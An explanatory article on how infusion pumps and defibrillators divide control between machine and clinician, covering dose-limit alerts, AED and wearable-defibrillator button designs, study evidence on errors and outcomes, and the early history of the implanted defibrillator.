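# Medical devices that stop treatment automatically but leave delivering it to a person

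## How pumps and defibrillators share control between machine and clinician

A defibrillator sends an electric shock through the heart to end a deadly rhythm. An infusion pump pushes a drug or another fluid into the body at a set rate. Both machines now do part of the clinician's work automatically, and manufacturers have split that work in ways that look inconsistent. The automated external defibrillator (AED) is the portable kind found in airports and schools. Its semi-automatic form analyzes the heart rhythm through pads on the chest, determines whether a shock is the right treatment and charges itself, but a person must press a button to deliver the shock. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), which a doctor places in the body of a patient at risk, detects the same dangerous rhythms and delivers the shock automatically.

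The person who presses the shock button on an AED does not check the machine's reading of the heart rhythm, and usually could not. *Evaluation Background*, from ECRI, an American non-profit that assesses medical equipment, describes typical users as people trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) but not certified to read a heart rhythm and recommend a shock. St John, the New Zealand ambulance organisation, explains that both semi-automatic and fully automatic models decide whether to shock, and that the button gives people time to stand back. By contrast, a nurse using an infusion pump chooses the drug and the dose, and the pump may block the infusion or stop it partway.

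### What an infusion pump does

*What Is an Infusion Pump?*, from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists nutrients, insulin, antibiotics, chemotherapy and pain relievers among the things pumps deliver. A syringe pump pushes a piston down a syringe, and a peristaltic pump uses rollers to squeeze fluid along a soft tube. Both mechanisms can run at a lethal rate as easily as at a safe one, so if a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the patient gets ten times the intended dose.

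"Smart" pumps are designed to catch that slip. The hospital loads each pump with a drug library, its own list of drugs and dose limits, and the pump compares what the nurse enters with the list. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse may override. The nurse cannot override a hard limit and must reprogram the dose to satisfy it. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, by Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) at the pump maker Baxter, adds a third kind of alert, for a new rate that differs too much from the current one. The nurse can override that too. *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, a review that covers portable pumps, uses "hard" slightly differently, for limits that a clinician can override by confirming, which Souza and colleagues would call soft.

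### Ventricular fibrillation and why minutes matter

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver chaotically and pump no blood. A shock can stop this and let an organised beat return. Doctors call a rhythm shockable if a shock is the right treatment for it. Ventricular fibrillation is the main shockable rhythm, and a very fast ventricular rhythm that produces no pulse is also shockable, but a flat line is not.

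Without blood flow, cell injury begins within 60 to 90 seconds, and irreversible brain damage accelerates after about four minutes if nobody starts CPR, according to Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026) in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The heart's rhythm also deteriorates, so a heart that a shock could have rescued progresses towards a flat line. Pagnoni and colleagues describe an early study of arrests in Las Vegas casinos, where 74 percent of patients survived if the first shock came within three minutes of a witnessed collapse and 49 percent if it came later.

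The best data on how outcomes worsen as the first shock is delayed come from the Netherlands. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, followed 3,723 people who had a witnessed collapse and whose first recorded rhythm was ventricular fibrillation. They counted a shock as successful if it stopped the fibrillation for at least five seconds. First shocks succeeded 93 percent of the time when they came less than six minutes after the emergency call, and 75 percent of the time when they came after more than sixteen. Each extra minute was associated with a 6 percent lower relative chance of leaving hospital alive, which compounds to a nearly 50 percent lower chance over ten minutes. The study was observational, and patients who get help quickly may differ in other ways, though the researchers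 adjusted for age, sex, early CPR and location.

If survival falls at the same rate over seconds as over minutes, a ten-second pause before someone presses the AED's shock button reduces the patient's chance of survival by about 1 percent. Waiting ten minutes for an ambulance crew who can read the rhythm reduces it far more. Most of an AED's benefit therefore comes from having the device judge whether a shock is needed.

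### Four things a machine may do alone

People use the word "automatic" for four abilities: refusing to start treatment, stopping it, withholding permission for it and delivering it. A device can have any of these without the others.

A pump will not start when the dose is outside a hard limit. This check compares the dose with the limit and uses no measurement of the patient. Souza and colleagues note that the user can still leave the drug library and run the pump in "basic mode", where the library's limits do not apply. Of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions, about 542,000, or 4 percent, ran that way, though the records cannot show how many of those came after the pump had blocked a dose.

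*Halting* means that the device automatically ends a treatment already under way, without anyone's approval. Pumps commonly halt for a fault in the line, such as a blockage or an air bubble. The US regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 880.5725*, mentions only that a pump may detect such faults and sound an alarm; the designer chooses whether it also stops the flow. An insulin pump with threshold suspend responds to the patient rather than the tubing, and stops insulin when measured glucose falls to a set level. Either way, the patient loses a treatment that somebody had decided to give. That may matter little for antibiotics but a great deal for a vasopressor, which a pump infuses continuously to keep up blood pressure.

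If an AED finds no shockable rhythm, it does not arm. It advises against a shock and guides the rescuer through CPR. Like a pump's hard limit, this prevents a person from delivering a treatment they want to give. But the AED checks the patient's heart rhythm, while the pump checks the order. A clinician can reprogram the pump's dose, but a bystander using an AED has no equivalent option. A semi-automatic AED delivers a shock only if the software detects a shockable rhythm and the rescuer chooses to give the shock.

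A semi-automatic AED cannot deliver a shock on its own, whereas a fully automatic one gives a warning and then shocks. Even with a fully automatic AED, a person has already determined that the patient has collapsed and does not respond by the time the pads are on. The FDA's summary for one such model, *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System*, rules out use on anyone responsive or conscious and leaves the rescuer to check for this.

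A defibrillator that the patient wears all day has no rescuer to rely on, so it has to check for consciousness itself. The LifeVest, a vest with electrodes and a battery pack, sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It then shocks unless the wearer presses and holds two buttons, whereas pressing the button on an AED delivers the shock. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, the maker's guide for ambulance crews, stresses that only the patient should press the LifeVest's buttons, because a relative who pressed them could block a shock that an unconscious patient needs. According to *Prevalence and Recovery of Arrhythmia‐Induced Cardiomyopathy*, the wearer has at least 25 seconds to respond.

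Wearers do use the buttons to hold off shocks. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* covered 1,300 people with newly diagnosed heart failure, 24 of whom developed sustained dangerous rhythms in their first 90 days with the vest. The vest shocked seven of them, and the other 17 were awake enough to hold it off. The buttons did not prevent every mistake, and nine people received inappropriate shocks, meaning shocks for a rhythm or signal that did not call for one.

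An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) delivers a shock without waiting for anyone's approval. A clinician programs in advance the criteria that a heart rhythm must meet to trigger one. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* assesses each shock against those criteria and traces inappropriate shocks to fast rhythms from the upper chambers, misread signals and faulty leads.

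The table compares the main devices. Its last column gives the default, which is what happens if no one present does anything after the device has been set up.

| Device | What the machine does alone | What it leaves to a person | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart infusion pump | Warns at soft limits, refuses doses beyond hard limits, stops for some faults in the line | Choosing the drug and dose, starting, restarting after a stop | The infusion runs as programmed, or stays off after a stop |
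| Manual defibrillator | Displays the rhythm and charges on command | Reading the rhythm, deciding, giving the shock | No shock |
| Semi-automatic AED | Analyses the rhythm, charges if it is shockable, will not arm if it is not | Attaching pads, clearing bystanders, pressing the button | No shock |
| Fully automatic AED | Analyses, charges, warns and shocks | Attaching pads, standing clear | Shock, if the rhythm is shockable |
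| Wearable defibrillator | Monitors continuously, sounds an alarm, shocks | Wearing it, holding the buttons to block a shock | Shock |
| ICD | Monitors from inside the body and shocks | Implanting it and programming the criteria | Shock |
| Insulin pump with threshold suspend | Stops insulin at a set glucose level | Setting that level and the insulin doses | Insulin stops when glucose reaches the level |
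| Automated insulin pump | Raises and lowers insulin from glucose readings | Choosing automated or manual mode, usually entering meals | Insulin keeps changing with the readings |

The semi-automatic AED and the wearable defibrillator both have software that reads the heart rhythm and a button for a person, but the buttons have opposite functions. The AED's button delivers the shock, so the patient goes untreated if a bystander panics and doesn't press it. The wearable defibrillator delivers the shock unless the wearer presses the button to stop it, so a wearer who has lost consciousness gets the shock.

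### Sensitivity and specificity

Any device that acts on a reading can fail by missing a case that needs action or by acting on one that does not. Sensitivity is the share the device identifies among cases that need action, and specificity is the share it leaves alone among cases that do not.

Suppose engineers test an AED on 200 recorded rhythms, 100 shockable and 100 not. It advises a shock for 95 of the shockable rhythms and 2 of the others, so its sensitivity is 95 percent and its specificity is 98 percent. The AED is then used in 1,000 cardiac arrests, 200 of which have a shockable rhythm (Stieglis and colleagues put the usual share at roughly 10 to 40 percent). At the same rates, it will correctly advise 190 shocks and miss 10. It will also advise a shock for 16 of the 800 patients who should not have one, so about one in thirteen of the shocks it advises will be a mistake, despite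 its 98 percent specificity.

How reassuring those figures are depends on what the device monitors. Rescuers attach an AED to people who have already collapsed. An ICD monitors a heart for years, and that heart beats acceptably nearly all the time, so a false-alarm rate that would be tolerable in an airport AED would soon become unbearable in an ICD. The two measures also apply to automatic stops. For a pump, sensitivity is the share of dangerous infusions that it halts, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves running. Designers can usually increase one by reducing the other. For instance, a lower glucose threshold for suspending insulin means fewer needless stops but more missed lows.

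### Device classes and routes to market

US law sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need: general controls for class I, special controls such as performance standards for class II, and premarket approval for class III (Federal Register, 2015). Most makers of class II devices use 510(k) clearance. The FDA's *Infusion Pump* glossary explains that the maker must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and so at least as safe and effective. Premarket approval requires evidence about the device itself, from laboratory tests and clinical investigations, and the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the most stringent type of application. It also gives the agency more control over manufacturing, because the maker must describe how it makes the device and file a supplement for any later change that affects safety or effectiveness.

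Infusion pumps are class II, and FDA records list them under the 510(k) route. AEDs are class III, and according to FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a 2015 order requires premarket approval for all of them. The class does not depend on whether the machine delivers treatment unaided. ZOLL's AED Plus went on sale as a semi-automatic model in 2002 and as a fully automatic one in 2012, each through 510(k) clearance, and a single premarket approval later covered both (FDA, 2017). In an order of December 2019, the FDA placed in class II the software that its records describe as raising or lowering insulin based on glucose readings. It cleared a version of the algorithm for the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, also through the 510(k) route, in an FDA letter (2025).

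European law instead classifies these devices by whether the machine or a person makes the diagnosis. Rule 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) puts a treatment device in class III, the strictest, if a built-in diagnostic function "significantly determines the patient management by the device", and names closed-loop systems and AEDs as examples. A closed-loop device measures the patient and adjusts treatment from the reading without human action. An automated insulin pump therefore falls under the same rule as a defibrillator that gives a shock only when a person presses a button.

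### Three views of where the line should fall

Some argue that a machine may refuse or stop a treatment by itself but that a person should deliver it, because there is usually time to restart a treatment stopped by mistake, but nobody can take back a shock or a dose.

Defenders of automatic delivery cite the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). They argue that when a patient has minutes to live and no one competent is present, requiring a person to deliver the treatment amounts to withholding it, and that a device with a good enough record should be allowed to deliver it automatically.

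Others think the distinction between stopping and delivering treatment matters little in itself. They would judge each device by how much harm a wrong action does, how much harm a missed one does, and how often each occurs. By that standard, a pump that automatically stops a vasopressor might need as strong evidence as a defibrillator that automatically delivers a shock.

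## The case for automating only the stop: infusion pumps

People who would let a machine stop a treatment but not deliver one can point to the infusion pump, which has divided the work roughly that way for more than twenty years. Their main argument is that a wrong stop usually leaves time to correct it. If a pump wrongly refuses a morphine infusion, the patient stays in pain while the nurse checks the order and enters it again. If the pump delivers ten times the right amount, the morphine is already in the patient's blood. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, can rescue most such patients if someone notices early, but severe cases can be fatal, according to *Intravenous Infusion Safety Initiative*, Maddox, Danello and colleagues' account of smart pumps at a two-hospital system. The argument is weaker for vasopressors, which some patients need without interruption to maintain their blood pressure.

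Refusing a dose also takes less information than choosing one. A pump can reject 90 milligrams of morphine an hour by comparing two numbers. To choose between 3 and 5 milligrams, someone has to know how much pain the patient is in, how well they are breathing and what else they have taken. The pump has almost none of this information. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) notes that smart pumps cannot detect a change in the patient's condition or an accidental change in the strength of the solution, and that a stand-alone pump may be giving the wrong drug to the wrong person.

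Someone also has to be accountable for the dose. Reves (2003), in *“Smart Pump” Technology Reduces Errors*, an early and enthusiastic account, still called the clinician "the central figure". PSQH's *Smart Pump Workarounds* reports on a 2011 panel, hosted by the pump maker CareFusion's safety centre, about a nurse's legal risk if she skips the safety software or overrides a warning and the patient is harmed. That question arises only because she is still responsible for the dose.

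### From the drug menu to the alarm

To set up a smart pump, a nurse first selects the care area, such as adult or neonatal intensive care, and the pump loads the dose limits for that area. The nurse then selects the drug and its concentration from the pump's drug library. The pump controls the volume of fluid delivered, so it uses the concentration to convert the dose into a flow rate. If a syringe holds 1 milligram of morphine per millilitre, a dose of 9 milligrams an hour requires a flow of 9 millilitres an hour. For drugs prescribed by body weight, the nurse also enters the patient's weight.

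Next she enters the dose, and the pump compares it with the library. *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety* (Rothschild and Keohane, 2008) gives insulin as an example. A rate of 20 units an hour is unusually high but sometimes right, so it might trigger a soft limit, whereas 200 units an hour should trigger a hard one.

During an infusion, the pump uses two sensors to detect the line faults that halt the flow. One detects air, and the other measures pressure, which rises when a kink or clot blocks the tubing. BD, which makes a widely used opioid pump, warns in *PCA Pause Protocol and Alaris™ EtCO₂ Module alarm settings* (2020) that the pump does not detect fluid leaking out of the vein into the surrounding tissue, and that blockage detection may not work as intended unless staff verify the pressure settings each time they turn the system on. Someone must also be close enough to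 hear an alarm. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a 2026 paper on self-adjusting infusions, notes that today's pumps do not routinely send messages to clinicians elsewhere.

### A tenfold morphine error

Reves describes a fatal case in which someone entered morphine as 90 milligrams an hour instead of 9.0. At that rate, the patient receives an hour's intended dose every six minutes. An older pump would have run at that rate. The table shows how a smart pump would handle this error and two smaller ones if the hospital had set a soft limit of 10 milligrams an hour and, in the last column, a hard limit of 20. The limits are invented for illustration.

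| Dose ordered (mg/h) | Dose entered (mg/h) | Soft limit only | Soft and hard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 90 | Warning; runs at 90 if the nurse confirms | Pump refuses |
| 1.5 | 15 | Warning; runs at 15 if the nurse confirms | Warning; runs at 15 if the nurse confirms |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | No alert | No alert |

All three are tenfold errors, but the pump rejects only one. It has no record of what the doctor ordered, so it can only check whether the entry would be reasonable for some patient in that care area. An error that multiplies a dose *d* by *k* triggers an alert only if *k* × *d* exceeds the limit.

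Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, tested how often dosing errors trigger an alert. They set soft limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki at 10 percent above the highest usual dose of each drug, then made 226 test entries for two imaginary babies. The usual doses triggered no alerts, and all 32 tenfold errors triggered one. Of the twofold, fivefold and tenfold errors combined, 73 percent triggered an alert. The usual dose of fentanyl, a strong opioid, ranged from 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram an hour, and the limit was 2.2. A nurse who doubled the lowest dose would enter 1.0 and get no alert, because that is an ordinary dose for another baby. When the researchers swapped the rates of two drugs, only 24 percent of the entries triggered an alert.

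So limits work best against very large errors. This fits the argument for automating only the stop, because those are the errors a machine can recognise without knowing much about the patient.

### What hard limits change

In *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and Cafazzo, 2010), nurses in a simulated hospital unit gave infusions with traditional pumps, smart pumps, and smart pumps with barcode readers. The results suggest that smart pumps reduce errors if they have barcode readers or hard limits. Soft warnings alone did not show the same benefit.

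*Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65,680 vasopressor pump entries from real wards at five hospitals in one network over 14 months, 19,377 of them before the hospitals added upper hard limits and 46,303 after. The share of entries that triggered an alert fell from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, while the share of alerts that were "effective", meaning they prevented an error, rose from 23.0 to 37.3 percent. For every 1,000 entries, alerts prevented about 11 errors before the change and about 15 after it, and the number of alerts that prevented nothing fell from about 36 to 25.

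Part of that improvement may come from the measure itself, since nobody can override a hard limit. The size of the excess is more informative. Before the change, doses above the soft limit exceeded it by an average of 188 percent, so they averaged nearly three times the limit. Afterwards the average excess was 95 percent. The standard deviation also fell from 380 to 128 percentage points, which suggests that a few enormous entries had been pulling the average up and that the hard limits removed them. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at those hospitals may have contributed.

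Some of the entries that hard limits block are many times the maximum dose. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues found that pumps in five adult intensive care units in Bogotá recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in 2023. One blocked entry was for 200 milligrams an hour of midazolam, a sedative with a limit of 15. Another was for 280 micrograms per kilogram a minute of the vasopressor noradrenaline, 350 times the limit. In an American neonatal unit, Melton, Timmons and colleagues found 160 blocked entries among more than 370,000 infusion starts, some of them for as much as 29 times the maximum dose (*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, 2019).

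But not every blocked entry is a mistake. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of their 160 individually. Fifteen were genuine discrepancies, and the other five may have come from nurses running the pump fast to fill new tubing before use. In Bogotá, the pumps blocked noradrenaline at 0.9 against a limit of 0.8, and fentanyl at 550 micrograms an hour against a limit of 500. A doctor treating a very sick patient may well have wanted those doses.

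This makes the reported counts of prevented errors hard to interpret. Souza and colleagues report a "good catch" in about 3 percent of the infusions that used the library. They count every hard-limit block as a good catch, whatever the reason for it, and these blocks make up 68 percent of their good catches. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a systematic review from 2025, cites a study that credited pumps with averting 36,942 deviations in 124,229 programmed infusions, or about 30 percent. The tenfold difference probably arose because the two studies counted different things or the hospitals set their limits differently, rather than because one group of nurses made ten times as many errors.

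### Whether fewer patients come to harm

Far fewer studies count injured patients. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) did so for 744 cardiac surgery admissions, comparing periods with the pumps' safety software on and off. Physicians judged each suspected event. Serious medication errors, a category that included near misses, came to 2.03 per 100 patient-pump-days with the software off and 2.41 with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. There were 14 preventable injuries with the software off and 11 with it on, too few to draw a conclusion from.

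However, the trial did not test hard limits, which nurses cannot override. Rothschild and Keohane, who helped run it, later explained that the pumps had only soft limits, which nurses frequently overrode, and a small drug library that was awkward to reach. The disappointing result is therefore evidence against soft warnings on a clumsy pump from 2002, but it provides little evidence about hard limits.

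Reviews of smart pumps as a whole have reached different conclusions. Ohashi, Dalleur and Dykes (2014), in *Benefits and risks of using smart pumps to reduce medication error rates*, found evidence that the pumps can prevent both administration errors and injuries, but also found alert fatigue and staff working around the software. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, described the results as varied. They cite an Australian study in which administration errors fell from 8.1 to 3.9 percent after smart pumps were introduced, and another study in which 67 percent of infusions had at least one discrepancy despite the pumps. Many such discrepancies have nothing to do with the dose. In one study they describe, the most common problems were missing or incorrect labels and breaches of the rules for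 changing tubing. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2021), by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, called the evidence insufficient to evaluate whether the pumps reduce medication errors.

In *PCA safety data review after clinical decision support and smart pump technology*, Prewitt, Schneider and Horvath (2013) studied pumps that let patients at Duke University Hospital give themselves opioids, and did find fewer injuries. Adverse drug events fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per 1,000 patient days after the hospital introduced smart versions of these pumps. But the hospital had also introduced computerised prescribing with built-in checks, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

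The evidence shows fewer and smaller wrong entries with hard limits alone, but it doesn't show fewer injured patients. A trial would need an enormous number of patients to detect a difference in injuries, so the lack of such evidence counts less against hard limits than it might seem to. In the neonatal unit, the pumps blocked only about one entry for every 2,300 infusion starts, and a nurse would have noticed some of those errors before they did harm. Still, noradrenaline at 350 times the limit would very probably have caused harm.

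A better reason for modest expectations is that most infusion errors fall within the limits. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a study of English hospitals, describes an earlier hospital-wide survey in which Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented one of these errors.

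### Bypassing the library and overriding the warnings

The protection also depends on staff using the library and heeding its warnings, and they often do neither. *Making drug delivery in the ICU safer* (Dimech, Le Page and colleagues, 2012) reports that average use of the safety software was just 50 percent at British sites that had installed it. The table lists this figure alongside the other studies.

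| Source | Setting and period | Bypassed the library | Soft warnings overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* | US cardiac surgery units, 2002 | 25% | Frequent, no figure |
| Dimech and colleagues | UK sites with the software, about 2012 | 50% | No figure |
| Melton and colleagues | US neonatal unit, 2014–2016 | 13% | 79% (upper limits) |
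| Souza and colleagues | 90 institutions, 2014–2020 | 4% | 93% |
| Narváez-Martínez and colleagues | Five ICUs in Bogotá, 2023 | 34% | No comparable figure |

The low figure from Souza and colleagues may understate how common bypassing is in hospitals generally, because the institutions had all enrolled in a programme to monitor their pumps' performance. The Bogotá figure comes from the library's first year in use. Both papers, published in 2026, suggest that bypassing remains common in some places and has become rare in others.

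Staff often have ordinary reasons to bypass the library. In the neonatal unit, it lacked many of the fluids nurses were giving, so they programmed those by hand. The habit can then spread to infusions where a limit would have helped. In *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, gives the example of a busy worker who enters the wrong flow rate outside the library and seriously injures the patient. It also cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about 10 percent of infusion errors and policy violations.

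Overrides have more to do with the number of warnings. The pumps in the Souza study produced 33 alerts for every 100 infusions that used the library. Twenty of those came from the rule that flags large rate changes, which a nurse may make on purpose while adjusting a drug to its effect. Staff overrode 98 percent of them. Melton and colleagues found that a single baby accounted for three-quarters of one month's alerts. If a nurse expects nearly every warning, she will probably confirm the important one out of habit too.

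Hard limits are less vulnerable to this fatigue because nurses can't dismiss them by pressing a confirm button. A nurse can still bypass them by switching to basic mode. This reduces the benefit of automatic refusal, but people who want clinicians to control the dose have good reason to keep the option, because it lets a clinician overrule a limit that is wrong for the patient. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits in Helsinki because a baby in intensive care may, exceptionally, need more than the usual maximum. If nurses couldn't bypass hard limits, the committee that wrote the library would decide the most such a baby could receive, perhaps years earlier and without seeing the baby.

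Using the library more would not fix everything, either. In the Souza study, institutions that used it for at least 95 percent of infusions overrode warnings about as often as the rest. Some serious errors also happen while staff are using the library, including three fentanyl overdoses that HSSIB investigated at one English hospital trust in November 2018. In one case, a doctor meant to give an extra 25 micrograms and the pump gave about 600. Someone had entered the wrong concentration when loading the syringe, so the pump calculated the wrong volume and emptied the syringe. Its dose limits did not catch the error because it was calculating the dose from the same wrong concentration. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the three patients came to serious harm.

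Leaving delivery to a person makes someone responsible for the dose, but the incidents also suggest that other people's earlier decisions may contribute to an overdose. The manufacturer found that users had set the pumps up incorrectly. But the trust had dropped a plan to use a single concentration of fentanyl after two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different strength. The trust's training also assumed that only nurses would operate the pumps, yet doctors gave at least two of the overdoses.

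More recently, some hospitals have replaced typing by linking the pump to the electronic prescription, which fills in the settings. This fixes the main weakness in the morphine example, because the pump receives the order itself instead of a range of reasonable doses. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, observed about 350 infusions before a health system linked its pumps and a similar number afterwards. Errors involving high-risk drugs fell from 12.8 to 6.8 per 100 infusions, but total errors, which included documentation mistakes, fell only from 114.6 to 96.5. Linking can also cause errors. NursingCenter (2018) describes a hospital whose IT department put the same barcode on two pumps, so the wrong data went into the records even though both patients were receiving the right infusions.

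### Opioid pumps that pause when breathing slows

Maddox and colleagues stress that opioids can slow a patient's breathing even at appropriate, correctly programmed doses. The risk is a particular concern with patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which the patient presses a button for a small dose of opioid and the pump then ignores the button for a set time. A patient who becomes too drowsy to press the button gets no more doses from it, but this natural safeguard fails if a well-meaning relative presses the button for them. LSUHSC's *Alaris® PCA module*, a nursing course from Louisiana State University's health sciences centre, lists risks that a dose limit can't detect, including button presses by relatives and conditions that can impair breathing, such as sleep apnoea and pneumonia.

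Nurses' checks on these patients can mislead. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* explains that the visit itself rouses the patient, who may then breathe faster until the nurse leaves. When staff chart vital signs every four hours, patients also usually go unmonitored for more than 90 percent of the time, according to *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*.

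Some PCA pumps therefore connect to a continuous monitor and pause if its readings fall too low. The monitor may be a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, or a capnograph, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide and breathing rate. Maddox and colleagues planned to buy an oximeter for every PCA pump, but bought capnographs instead after their trials showed that capnographs gave earlier warning of trouble. One reason may be that many of these patients receive extra oxygen, which can keep the oximeter's reading up for a while even as breathing fails.

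In one of BD's example set-ups, the monitor sounds an alarm when breathing slows to 7 breaths a minute, and the pump pauses at 5. Staff can change the pause setting at the bedside, but not to below 4, the minimum the hospital has chosen. According to LSUHSC, the pump displays a message when it pauses, and the monitor keeps sounding its alarm for as long as the readings stay outside the limits. Staff can also switch the pause off while leaving the monitor running.

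Like threshold suspend for insulin, the pause is an automatic stop triggered by the patient's condition. SEDASYS, a machine that sedated patients for routine procedures, applied the same idea to an anaesthetic. A needless pause leaves the patient in pain until someone restarts the pump, which is usually tolerable. But a pause only prevents further doses. The opioid already in the body keeps working, and the patient may need naloxone or help breathing, so much of the benefit depends on the alarm bringing someone to the bedside. BD describes the capnograph as only an aid to assessing the patient and warns staff not to use it as an apnoea monitor, which detects when breathing stops.

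The most encouraging results come from a before-and-after study described by Patient Safety Solutions, a commentary site. After capnographs and pumps with the pause feature were introduced, severe reactions to opioids fell 79 percent, from 3.08 to 0.64 per 10,000 patients, or about one fewer for every 4,100 patients. Unlike the studies of hard limits, this one measured harm to patients. However, patients had previously been monitored mainly with pulse oximeters, so the better monitor and the automatic pause arrived together. Most of the drop may have come from the earlier alarm, which would have brought a nurse sooner. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare patients on pumps that pause with patients who have the same monitor and only an alarm.

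## The case for automating the shock: implanted defibrillators

An opioid pump's alarm helps only if a nurse is close enough to hear it. A person whose heart starts to fibrillate at home may have nobody nearby, and loses consciousness within seconds, too soon to call for help or reach a defibrillator. About two-thirds of people who die suddenly do so outside hospital, according to research cited in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985). A device that needed someone to press a button would not help many of them.

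After a few minutes, a missed shock is as irreversible as a mistaken one. Invention & Technology's *A Shock To The System*, a popular history, describes experiments on dogs in the 1930s in which a shock that came more than two minutes late could not restart the heart unless someone had massaged it by hand in the meantime. A mistaken shock hurts and occasionally does more serious harm, but the patient usually survives it. Someone who accepts this comparison will tolerate a fair number of mistaken shocks to avoid missing a necessary one.

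### Mirowski's proposal and Lown's objections

In 1966 Harry Heller, chief of medicine at Tel Hashomer Hospital in Israel, died suddenly at dinner. He had suffered repeated bouts of a fast ventricular rhythm after a heart attack. A lecture from MHIF (2025), a heart research foundation in Minneapolis, traces the implanted defibrillator to his death. His former assistant, Michel Mirowski, wanted a defibrillator that such patients could carry inside their bodies.

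By 1970 Mirowski had a laboratory model that worked in dogs. A sensor in the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers, detected fibrillation. About 50 seconds later the device sent 30 to 50 joules through the heart, and if the shock stopped the fibrillation, it went back to standby. He suggested implanting a clinical version, temporarily or permanently, in patients especially prone to fibrillation.

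Bernard Lown, who had introduced the direct-current external defibrillator a decade earlier, opposed the idea in an editorial he wrote with Paul Axelrod (Lown and Axelrod (1972), in *Implanted standby defibrillators*). Lown doubted that the device could detect fibrillation reliably, or that it would still work after a long time on standby. He worried that its shocks would damage the heart muscle, and he had ethical misgivings about causing fibrillation on purpose to test it. His main objection was that doctors had no precise way to tell who would fibrillate, so they would have to burden a large group of people with the device to save very few. He thought the rare patient with frequent episodes would do better in a coronary care unit, with drugs or surgery. The editorial called the implanted defibrillator "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application" (quoted in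 Chaikhouni (2010), *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8*).

The dispute over implanted defibrillators was mainly about their reliability, the alternatives, and the number of people who would carry one without benefiting from it. Little of it concerned whether a machine should give a shock without a person's approval, although in a coronary care unit the staff would in practice have given the shock.

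The exchange went on for about a year. Arthur Moss, a cardiologist in Rochester, New York, wrote to ask whether the critics could foresee that someone else's research would prove impractical. Mirowski's side had a good answer to the suggestion of a coronary care unit, since a unit protects patients only while they are in it. Reporting the first three human implants in 1980, Mirowski, Reid and Mower wrote that the device should protect people "whenever and wherever they are stricken". They had a weaker answer to the question of who should get the device. Mirowski used to tell colleagues, only half joking, that it needed no trials because he knew it worked.

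Others shared Lown's doubts. According to *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a history of the device, a major pacemaker company backed the project in 1970 but dropped it two years later because it saw no market. Medrad, a small equipment firm, took over the engineering. When Mirowski showed a film of a dog collapsing and getting up again after an automatic shock, a few colleagues accused him of having trained the dog, so he added the heart tracing to the film.

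Surgeons first implanted a defibrillator in a person on 4 February 1980, at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes the patient, a 57-year-old woman with recurrent fibrillation some years after a heart attack. The device later stopped another episode of her fibrillation.

### How an ICD detects a dangerous rhythm

King-Rankine and colleagues describe how an early model, the AID-B, detected a dangerous rhythm. It checked whether the ventricles were beating faster than a preset rate and how much time the heart's electrical signal spent at its baseline. A normal signal returns to the baseline between beats, but a fibrillating heart's signal rarely does. If the rhythm met both criteria, the device charged and gave a shock of about 25 joules, some 10 to 30 seconds after the rhythm began. If that failed, it could give three more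 at 30 joules. It then needed 35 seconds without fibrillation before it could start again.

Their own patient, a 60-year-old man, is an example of who received these devices. His fast heart rhythms had persisted despite surgery and every available drug, and on one day in April 1984 his doctors had to shock him more than 20 times through a temporary catheter. They implanted an AID-B the next month. When they tested it a few days later while he was awake, he felt a sudden blow to the chest that he found painful but tolerable. Within six months the device had ended nine spontaneous episodes.

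The earliest devices were also "committed", meaning that once they had detected a dangerous rhythm, they fired even if the rhythm had since stopped. Clinicians could not reprogram them. Modern ICDs give clinicians far more settings and apply more checks, but they still check the heart rate first.

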